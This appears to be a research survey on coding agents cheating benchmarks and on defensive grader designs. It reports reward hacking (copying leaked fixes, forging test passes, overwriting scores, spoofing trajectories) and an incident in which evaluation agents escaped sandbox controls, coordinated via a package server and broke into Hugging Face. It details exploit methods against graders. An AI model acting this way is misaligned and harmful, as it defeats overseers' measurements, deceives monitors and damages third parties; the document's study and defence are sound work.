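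The formula assumes that agents pick references at random and that their behaviour stays fixed, but the experiments followed the same general pattern. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions usually diluted the hacks. On hard problems, hacks persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the process-ending exploit became more common. The reasons given in code comments for ending the process early also became more persuasive.

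Every agent delivered fewer hacks when it had to check whether its own code solved the problem or bypassed the grader, though most still delivered some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the leaky grader had passed the code. Even the best reviewers rejected some correct solutions.

### What developers found in their own training runs

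In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports removing the link to GitHub, the branches and the tags from its training repositories so that agents couldn't look up the fixes they were meant to write. Late in training, the agents began to get around this by restoring the link, copying the project again or downloading the fixes with other tools.

The team kept network access open because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and the name of a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team reported that the cheating had effectively stopped, but it gave no count. The rule would not stop an agent from downloading a copy of the fix from another website, and Poolside's agents tried such sites when GitHub was blocked.

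Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had similar trouble with GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model tried to cheat during training more often than its predecessor. It downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the disk for grading files. Sometimes it found the secret test cases and passed them to a script that wrote the solution.

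Zhipu's defence uses a set of rules to flag suspicious commands, then a language model to judge the intent behind each one. If a command is meant to cheat, the system blocks it and returns a dummy response so that the agent's attempt at the task can continue. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the same account and adds that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 with a method that uses a second model to judge each attempt individually instead of comparing it with a group.

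Blocking a command keeps the agent from getting the answer, but the agent may still keep trying. If it tries to download the fix, gets nothing and then solves the task honestly, the attempt still earns full reward. Training then reinforces every step of the attempt, including the failed download, unless the developer penalises that step separately.

For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi first cleaned the training tasks and closed off access to published fixes. A grading model then compared the attempts at each task and gave zero reward to any that it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. Some of the leaks came from the way Xiaomi had built the tasks. The builders had applied the reference fix to check that each task worked, and this left behind logs and compiled files that could reveal the fix.

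Xiaomi then ran a "hack agent" on the cleaned tasks to look for remaining leaks. The agent found many leaks that the team had not seen in training, and the team repeated the clean-up until it found no more. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any that Xiaomi's checks missed.

### Does leaky training cause cheating on benchmarks?

These accounts suggest that agents learn to cheat in training and then do the same on benchmarks. But the developers saw the cheating appear as their models became more capable, and a more capable model may just be better at finding leaks. Separating the two explanations requires training the same model with and without a reward for cheating.

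The Qwen team came close to this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It trained Qwen-Turbo twice, once on test results alone and once with a monitor added. The monitor checked each trajectory for shortcuts, such as opening the original pull request, and lowered the reward for the steps involved. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The team tested both versions on three benchmarks. In the table, a "clean" pass is one where the monitor flagged no shortcut.

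| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the version trained without the monitor triggered it in 51.5% of attempts, compared with 2.1% for the version trained with it. Both versions started from the same model, so this is good evidence that rewards in training affect cheating on benchmarks. A developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the version that cheated more on all three benchmarks.

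The rise in clean passes probably exaggerates how much better the monitored version is at fixing bugs. Every pass that used a shortcut counts as a failure, although the model could have solved some of those tasks without one, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's strict harness. The same monitor was used in training and to count the shortcuts, so the model may have learned to take shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. Rerunning the tasks without access to the repository history or the web would test both possibilities.

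In the team's training data, about 60% of all attempts passed. The pass rate was 72.3% when the agent retrieved a solution and 41.5% when it tampered with the grading software. On these tasks, retrieving a solution was therefore associated with more reward than average, and tampering with less.

This is only a correlation. Agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing, just as Gui found that models usually search a repository's history after an honest attempt stalls. The team had removed the later commits, but agents still searched the history in 21% of attempts. These attempts passed slightly less often than average, so agents can apparently keep a habit that takes little effort after it stops helping them.

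Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a blog post about Zheng and colleagues' revised benchmark, reports that GLM-5.2's score fell from 78.8% to 57.3% when the researchers closed the leaks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by less than one point. Vaughan attributes GLM-5.2's fall to its training, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training was the cause. Zhipu itself had reported only 62.1% for GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder. That is much closer to the score with the leaks closed, so Zhipu's published result may have contained little of the inflation that Vaughan describes.

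Models can also pick up an exploit without further training. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the conftest.py exploit after seeing a few examples. We don't know whether their earlier training had made them more willing to do so.

The evidence that leaky training is a cause is stronger for looking up fixes than for forging test results. Several developers saw lookups emerge during training, and the Qwen experiment shows that changing the reward nearly eliminates the shortcuts its monitor can detect. For forged results, OpenAI reported that a model learned to exit early, but the detailed experiments began by teaching models the exploits. When Hu and colleagues skipped that step but kept the rest of the training, the agents passed on almost no hacks, which suggests that small models rarely discover these exploits on their own. Larger models may already know them from public code and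 documentation.

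## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face during an evaluation

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, models picked up exploits because the researchers showed them other models' code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, found a way to share exploits with each other on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents spent much of their effort trying to deceive the benchmark's grader.

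Most of what we know comes from two reports published in August, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information from METR's report.

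### What ExploitGym checks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The team's academic members designed the benchmark, but the team also includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models it tested. Each task gives the agent a program and an input that triggers a flaw in it. The agent has to turn that input into an attack that runs the agent's own code on a separate target. A successful attack lets the agent read a flag, which it submits as proof.

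The flag proves that the agent got in, but not how. Software often has several flaws, and the agent may find an easier one than the task specifies. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore added a judge, a second agent that reads the trajectory and the attack code and decides whether the attack used the specified flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those attempts passed the judge. People also labelled 58 trajectories; one version of the judge agreed with them on all 58, and another on 56.

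Some of the tasks have no solution, because some flaws only let an attacker crash a program. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark's developers estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual security protections turned off.

### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI's agents could install software from Artifactory, a package repository the company ran for them. Many agents shared one copy and could see traces of each other's activity. In May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

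In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

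OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off to measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model and had deactivated it after the incident.

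Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder in Artifactory whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. ExploitGym calculates each flag from details of the task and a starting value called a seed. OpenAI's run used the default seed, so the agents could calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. Using a new secret seed for each run would have prevented this.

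Agents also got past the sandbox's network controls and reached the public internet. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

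They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same Berkeley group. They used someone else's installation of CyberGym on the cloud service Modal as a base for the attack. Modal told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a customer had left the installation open to anyone on the internet and that its own platform was not compromised.

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on July 20, while investigating a separate alert.

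### The judge that OpenAI did not run

The agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first night. They did not submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the judge to find out where the flags came from. But METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the judge. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the calculated flags would have passed.

Because of this mistake, the agents spent days trying to fool a judge that did not exist. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, since they thought the judge might spot the flag in its trajectory. Some tried to swap the target for a version they could attack through the given flaw. Others tried to alter the record of their actions or interfere with the grading.

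To find out how the grading worked, some agents left a script running that would post a message when the scorer opened their flag file. An agent's run ends when it submits, so only other agents could have used this information. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Stopping all of an agent's processes before opening its flag file would have prevented this.

The agents also learned to make one command appear in the trajectory while a different one ran. METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 trajectories. The cases it found were small tests, and the preparations were still visible in the record. However, the audits by Cursor, CAISI and others all assumed the trajectory was a true record of what the agent did. With agents this capable, evaluators also need a log of what the machine ran, kept where the agent can't change it.

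If the agents had known that nobody would read their trajectories, many would probably have submitted the calculated flags, and OpenAI would have recorded passes on impossible tasks. Some may have done so anyway, and METR did not look closely enough at final submissions to rule this out. Expecting a judge probably discouraged the agents from seeking false passes, but it also gave them a reason to investigate the scorer.

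The missing judge may also explain a disagreement about how many tasks are impossible. The developers' estimate implies about 270 to 360, but OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has solved. If OpenAI's count also relied on the flag alone, some of the tasks it counts as solved may have been solved through a different flaw.

Running the judge would have caught some false passes, but it would not have stopped the attack, because the judge reads a trajectory only after the attempt has ended, and only if the agent captured the flag. An agent that broke into another company and never submitted a flag would have failed the task, and the judge would not have read its trajectory. Wang, Schiller and colleagues also did not report testing the judge on trajectories that an agent had altered.

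Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's developers, told Doan and Anderson in an interview for *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the team had expected models to look for shortcuts. In earlier cases, models had stayed within the sandbox and the code they were given.

### Test answers or the scorer

The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face to cheat "by stealing the answers". In another early account, Doan and Anderson also described a search for test answers. OpenAI similarly wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online.

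METR, which had earlier caught models tampering with its own scorers, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". It had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in finding a solution or other agents' trajectories. When the model assigned each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or trajectories for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for its analysis.

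The agents' situation supports METR's view. They already had the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. If they were right, there was no solution to steal. But the search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent wanted to open a restricted dataset of CyberGym trajectories, and the private CyberGym files that agents later took could have contained solutions.

The two accounts are closer than they seem, because "answer" can mean either the flag or a working attack through the given flaw. The agents didn't need to steal flags, since either a working attack or a good enough way to deceive the judge they expected would have satisfied it. METR found the two motives hard to separate. METR's account better fits the hundreds of agents that joined on July 11, but the search for solutions better explains why agents turned to Hugging Face at all.

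Unclear instructions explain little of the intrusion, since OpenAI's prompt told agents to use only the flaw they were given and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One went ahead because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but none that tried to alert a human.

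Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents with these tasks also had more time to explore, since they could not finish early. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

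Training probably contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by comparing outputs. It found a way into the environment that held the library, copied the code and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing of infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs. It also reports, from its own preliminary tests, that its production instructions and software can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely.

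### What a permitted service allows

OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct internet access but allowed connections to Artifactory so that agents could install packages. Such a rule controls which addresses an agent can reach, but not what it does there. Agents used Artifactory, which was meant for downloading software, as a message board and a file store. The permissions for installing packages also let them create folders, so they could do this without breaking into anything, and fixing security flaws in Artifactory would not have shut down the message board.

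A shared service also undermines the score, because a benchmark treats each attempt as a separate measurement. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task, and each has a 10% chance of solving it alone. On average, one in ten attempts should pass. If the first agent to succeed can post its solution for the others to copy in time, all ten pass whenever at least one solves it, which happens with probability

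1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The expected pass rate rises from 10% to 65%, although no agent has become better at the task. On OpenAI's board, agents with the same task did form teams, some to solve it and others to cheat.

The channel can also connect runs at different times. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Starting each agent in a new container doesn't prevent this if the containers share a service that keeps what earlier agents wrote.

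The safest approach is to install everything the task needs in advance and give the agent no network access. Where that is impractical, the evaluator can give each run its own read-only copy of the packages and delete it afterwards. The evaluator also has to check what the package service can reach, since an agent may be able to use the service's connections. Cursor's strict harness left package registries open for the same practical reason as OpenAI. The network rules in SplitBench, a benchmark design discussed below, need the same scrutiny.

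OpenAI's first fix, in early July, removed the shared credentials and restricted the requests agents could make to Artifactory. Agents had a new message board running within two days. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' environment and barred high-risk tests from even indirect access to the live internet.

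## Terminal-Bench: moving the tests out of the agent's environment

Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran its hidden tests in the agent's own container after the agent had finished. Unlike OpenAI's agents, an agent there did not have to search for the scorer, because it could influence the tests by altering its container. The benchmark's maintainers have since moved the tests to a separate container, and several research groups have studied how much this kind of separation helps.

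### Why the tests ran in the agent's container

Some of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 require a running server or a configured machine, which is easiest to test in the agent's container. Grading there also means the task's author doesn't have to predict which files a solution will change.

Only a minority of the tasks need to stay in that container. Houlamy and colleagues tried to grade all 89 from copied files and succeeded with 68. They excluded ten because the task needed special privileges or system files, required a running process, or left its result outside any folder they could copy. They excluded the other 11 for reasons such as size or a speed target.

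Sharing the container is what let BenchJack, the Berkeley auditing program, forge passes by replacing a download tool:

1. While working on the task, the agent replaces the container's download tool with its own version.
2. The agent stops, and the harness starts the test script in the same container.
3. The script calls the download tool to fetch a test runner. The replaced tool installs a modified runner instead.
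4. The modified runner reports success whether or not the agent solved the task.

The exploit works without the agent touching the tests, because the test script relies on system tools that the agent could change. The test runner has to be in an environment that the agent never controlled. Installing it in advance in the agent's container would not help, because the agent could then replace it directly.

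An agent can find exploits without seeing the tests. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models without access to the grading code to pass tasks without solving them. The models found an exploit for 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of these exploits would work in any container. For example, one agent passed a check for a system setting by writing the setting as a comment, which has no effect. Others depended on the tests running in the same container as the agent. On a similar benchmark, an agent replaced the program that lists screen resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

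Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports several cases of cheating and reward hacking in submissions to the 2.0 leaderboard. Its one example is an agent that found solutions online. The maintainers now require a trajectory for every passing attempt and give zero to any attempt that involved reward hacking.

Version 2.1, from May 2026, mostly repaired faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that an audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and that fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points without changing the ranking much. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on this version to measure cheating. It plants two loopholes, a hidden solution and readable tests, and adds watchers that record whether the agent uses them, so no language model has to judge the trajectory. But the watchers start up with the agent's environment, so a capable agent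 might be able to disable them.

### Copying only the result

The same team makes Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, and announced in May 2026 that tasks could run their tests in a separate container (Harbor, 2026). The task's author lists the files that count as the result. When the agent stops, Harbor copies those files into the test environment and runs the tests there. The replaced download tool and anything the agent left running stay in the agent's container. The task's author can also install the test software beforehand and cut off the network.

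The drawback is that the tests can check only the copied files, not the running processes. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026 with 74 tasks, uses this arrangement and requires results that fit in files. These files can be large, such as a database snapshot or an entire virtual machine image, so a task author can still ask for a configured system.

Keeping the files also lets the maintainers fix a flawed test and regrade old attempts without running the agents again. But they can't recover information that the files don't contain, such as where the agent got its answer. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access and tells them not to look for task-specific solutions, an instruction its maintainers call "surprisingly effective".

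DeepSWE also uses a separate test environment, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that any file the agent's patch adds is present when the tests start. The conftest.py exploit on SWE-bench relied on the same weakness.

Moving the tests to a separate container also doesn't protect them from each other. Houlamy and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the program first as Python and then as compiled C in the same container, so the Python code can replace the C program with one that prints the expected answer. A new container for both tests would not prevent this, because the swap happens during grading, so each test needs its own container.

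### Running the submission under a restricted account

In September 2026, contributors opened issue 2086 on Terminal-Bench's GitHub page to audit how agents could hack the tests while they run. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Harbor responded in October by proposing the Rewardkit Worker, and Terminal-Bench began to adopt it in November in pull request 2317. The Worker is an addition to Harbor's *Reward Kit*, a package for writing graders.

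A grader can use the Worker to run submitted code under an account with few permissions. In the invented page-counting task, the expected answer, 11, would be in a file that only the grader's account can read. The grader would start the submitted function through the Worker, pass it the 101 entries and get a number back. The grader would then compare that number with 11 in its own process. The submission could not read the answer or change the comparison.

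This protection depends on how the author writes the check. According to the Worker's design document, a program can still fool a grader that relies on the program's exit status. Authors also have to opt in to the Worker, and a task's tests still share one container.

The expected answers stay in that container too, so the design relies on the kernel to keep the two accounts apart. In the OpenAI incident, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to act outside a container and gain administrator access to the underlying machine. A similar flaw would let a submission read the answers.

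Other frameworks divide the work differently. Inspect AI is the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The table is based on the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Framework | Where submitted code runs for grading | What protects the grader | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | The agent's container | No separate environment | Tools, files and processes the agent left |
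| Harbor, separate container (DeepSWE) | A new container | Only listed files or a patch cross over | Submitted code that interferes with the tests |
| Harbor with the Worker | A new container, restricted account | File permissions and a separate process | Checks of exit status, kernel flaws, tests that share a container |
| Inspect AI | Usually the agent's sandbox | Scoring code runs on the host | Tests run on a system the agent changed |
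| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Separate user accounts | State the agent left, administrator access |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | No separate environment | Tools, files and processes the agent left |

Inspect AI's arrangement is less safe than it looks. An agent can't edit scoring code on the host, but that code often has to run a test in the agent's sandbox and use the result. If the agent has replaced a program the test calls, the scoring code still works correctly but uses a false result.

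Terminal-Bench keeps changing. Version 4.0 came out in August 2026 with 66 tasks, according to *Agentic Coding* by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors. This version dropped eight tasks, two of them because their solutions had become public. Houlamy and colleagues count four releases after 2.0 and write that the newest has a hardened grader. Versions 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0 account for only three of these. A change to the grader alone raises the second digit of the version number, so the fourth may be 4.1.

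### How much separation removes

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what each kind of isolation achieves. Their tool, also called BenchShield, follows an evaluation from set-up to final score and looks for points where the agent could influence the result. They sorted the known failures into seven dimensions, each with its own condition for a trustworthy score.

| Dimension | Condition | Effect of a separate test environment |
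|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected information | Removes most exposure |
| Authority | The agent can't control the grader's files or tools | Removes most exposure |
| Handoff | Only declared results reach the grader | Removes most exposure |
| Source of the score | The score comes from trusted output | Removes most exposure |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests don't count as passes | None |
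| Release and reset | Logs and leftovers don't help later runs | Some |
| Meaning | Passing the tests means the agent did the intended task | None |

The results come from 456 human-labelled trajectories, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Of the 456, 314 contained reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues assessed whether each safeguard, used alone, would have made each recorded exploit impossible. On the first four dimensions, a separate test environment would have blocked every recorded exploit in 82–95% of the affected task packages.

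The other five safeguards removed less of the exposure. Hiding the test files until grading removed most of the exposure on observation. Running the agent without administrator rights removed about half of the exposure on observation and authority. Making the task files read-only removed a third of the exposure on authority. Restricting the container's access to the kernel and blocking the network each removed about 2%.

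The 2% figure for the network is surprisingly low, given that Cursor's audit found that Opus 4.8 copied fixes from the web in more than half of its SWE-bench Pro trajectories. The difference probably comes from the sample. Most of the exploits in BenchShield's collection took place on the agent's own machine, and some came from agents that had been told to cheat. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how much copying a network block would prevent on SWE-bench.

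It is also odd that separation had so much left to fix, since most of the task packages came from Terminal-Bench 3, which already separates the two containers in its released form. The collection includes several versions of many tasks, taken from the maintainers' own checks, so some may date from before the change. The method tests only whether an old exploit would still work, but agents faced with a separate container might look for new ones.

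Two Terminal-Bench 3 cases show how a wrong submission can pass even when the grader runs in a separate container. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The agent's file turned on a debugging option that skips the final check, then supplied a false proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in its own container and gave full marks. The agent was allowed to submit the file, but the file also controlled the program that was supposed to check it. The grader should choose the checker's settings itself, where a submission can't override them.

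In the second case, the agent had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. It passed all ten tests, as did another agent that did the same task honestly. As with the copied fixes on SWE-bench, only a record of what each agent did can distinguish the two runs.

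For this reason BenchShield also records what happens during a run, both inside the container and in the software around it. Language models then review the parts that need interpretation. In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of those, or 96%. It gave no verdict on the other 18, mostly because evidence was missing or contradictory. It never certified a run in which the agent had tried to cheat, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating.

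A language model that saw only the trajectory and the benchmark's own result was right 36% of the time. This is weak evidence against reading trajectories in general, because 36% is unusually low for a yes-or-no question and METR's automatic judge did far better on METR's runs.

Zheng and colleagues also report that BenchShield found complete exploit routes for 77% of the Terminal-Bench 3 cases, compared with 23% for BenchJack. They ran BenchJack without its final stage, in which it writes and tests exploits. BenchShield has its own commercial connection, since two of its authors work at BenchFlow, whose evaluation software it extends. But the two teams are not simply rivals, since Hao Wang, who led the BenchJack audit, is an author of both papers.

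### An attacker who can read the tests

Separating the tests from the agent's environment seems to protect the grader much less when the attacker knows how the tests work. Zeng and colleagues measured this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, first after moving the tests to a separate container and then after repeated rounds of attack and repair.

To move a task's tests out of the agent's environment, their software runs the reference solution and notes which files it changes. These files, usually along with the whole working folder, make up the list of files the grader copies. A "hacker" agent then reads the grading code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" agent changes the tests, the set-up or the list of copied files, and the hacker attacks the new version.

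A fixer can stop attacks by making the tests reject everything, so each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewing model first looks for changes to what the task requires. The software then replays known correct solutions, and finally a new agent tries to solve the task honestly. In one case, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed the new agent's solution because it no longer copied a file that solution needed. The fixer put the file back on the list of files to copy.

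Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether today's models could prepare benchmarks for stronger ones, so they used GPT-5.6 Luna as both the hacker and the fixer, then tested the result with three stronger models. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker. The table shows the share of its attempts that passed by cheating.

| What Opus 5 knew | Original tasks | After separation | After repair |
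|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Running the tests outside the agent's environment was very effective against known exploits, because many of them need the tests to run there, but it barely hindered an attacker that had the grading code. The repairs helped more, but Opus 5's attacks still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on 73 of the 102 tasks. Honest attempts passed about as often as before (91.2%, compared with 93.1%).

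One task from the astronomy library Astropy shows why the repairs took so many rounds. At first, the grader copied the whole working folder, so the hacker submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer limited the copy to the one file the agent had to change. The hacker then used that file to disable the function that compares numbers. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker's code found it in memory and overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers, skipped tests and ended the run early.

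All of these later attacks were possible because the submitted code still ran in the same process as the tests. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to exploit the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that had been repaired only once. Three attempts are too few to show that the task is secure.

The 63.1% reflects more than broken isolation. Test code often contains the expected answers, so an attacker who can read it may be able to submit them without touching the grader. The figure also depends on a language model's judgment of which passes counted as cheating. Houlamy and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that the grader still produces its verdict in the environment where the agent's code runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of readable answers from the effect of this shared environment.

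The figure is a worst case, since Opus 5 had instructions to cheat and a copy of the grading code. An attacker with this much knowledge is still a reasonable concern, because Terminal-Bench's tests are public and newer models may have seen them in training.

More rounds kept helping, though by less each time. Opus 5's success rate with the grading code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The corresponding final rates were higher on two other collections, at 81.1% on KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) and 74.2% on SETA (automatically generated terminal tasks). Terminal-Bench has adopted an earlier version of the method to audit its tasks. Ivan Bercovich, one of the paper's authors, is also a senior reviewer for the benchmark.

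### A grader written for hostile code

The company Klavis AI assumed from the start that submitted code might attack the grader. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes 69 tasks in which an agent develops one codebase over 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next. After each step, Harbor copies the agent's workspace to a separate container and grades it there.

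The grader ignores any compiled program in the workspace and builds the submission from source. The build and the resulting program both run under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. Before computing the score, the grader stops every process the agent's code has started. A failed build, a missing test or a timeout earns zero. This rule addresses failure handling, which separate containers left unchanged in BenchShield's analysis.

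Several of these rules came from attacks on earlier versions. On a file-server task, a background process waited for the grader to finish and then overwrote the score. The grader now passes the score through a channel that the submission can't write to. On a task to build tools for the Go language, a submitted program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. Only the administrator's account can read that file now.

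Speed tests needed a different fix. One submission was supposed to make an encryption function faster, but it stored earlier outputs and returned them when an input was repeated. This made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input slightly on every timed call, so stored outputs are useless.

A submission can also pass by running another program that does the work. In a task to write a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format, one submission contained a compressed copy of the official compiler and ran it. The grader now searches the agent's files for copies of the original code, even inside compressed files. It also uses modified versions of public test suites, because an agent might remember the original answers.

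Zeng, Liu and Lin tested each repair against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solution. These tests are a sensible minimum, but they don't show how well the grader would resist a new attacker. In the Astropy task, every repair stopped the previous attack, but the hacker then found another.

Strict checks are also risky in a benchmark of this kind, because an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every step. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, a perfect agent would fail an eight-step task about 15% of the time, since 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85. Two rounds of review by experienced engineers should reduce such errors, but a search for copied code or unexpected programs can still reject honest work.

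The expected outputs remain in the container where the submitted code runs, as they do with the Rewardkit Worker. A submission that gained administrator access there could read them.

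## SplitBench: keeping the expected answers away from the submission

SplitBench, a framework that Houlamy and colleagues proposed in a November 2026 preprint, keeps the expected answers out of the test environment, so a submission can't read them there even with administrator access. The submitted code runs in that environment, but the tests only report what it returned. A separate program on the host machine holds the expected answers and determines the verdict.

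### From "abcdef"[::2] to "ace"

Houlamy and colleagues explain the design with a task from DeepSWE. ABS is a small scripting language whose interpreter is written in Go. It can already slice strings, and the agent has to add a step to these slices, as in Python. For example, "abcdef"[::2] should take every second letter and return "ace". A step of -1 should reverse the string, and a step of 0 should produce an error.

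DeepSWE's own tests for this feature contain the expressions, the expected results and the code that compares them. When the tests run, all of this shares a process with the interpreter that the agent changed. SplitBench puts the parts in different places:

1. The agent works on the interpreter in its own container. It can try out any ABS expressions it likes, but none of these runs count.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench compares the project's folder with the original and collects every file that changed. It leaves out Go test files and compiled leftovers. A system tool that the agent replaced is outside the folder, so it stays behind.
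3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the original image and builds the interpreter there.
4. It sends the expressions, without the expected results, to a small program in the test environment called the adapter.
5. The adapter runs each expression through the interpreter and returns what came out, such as the string "ace".
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the agreed format and size.
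7. A program on the host, called the Oracle, compares each returned value with the expected one.

DeepSWE already applied the agent's work to a clean environment, so the change is in the last four steps. The full conversion of this task covers 12 tests with 109 inputs.

The container that collects the changed files has to read whatever the agent left, so SplitBench treats it as possibly compromised too. The container has no network access and runs nothing from the agent's folder, and SplitBench checks its output. An agent that took over the container would gain nothing, because a false list of changed files could only describe files the agent could have written anyway.

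Some tasks don't require running the submission. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the file and compares the moves with the expected ones.

### Why a forged "passed" has no effect

The adapter has to load the submitted code to run it, so the submission can take over the adapter and send any reply. SplitBench is designed on the assumption that this will happen. Replying "passed" doesn't help the submission, because the Oracle requires a value.

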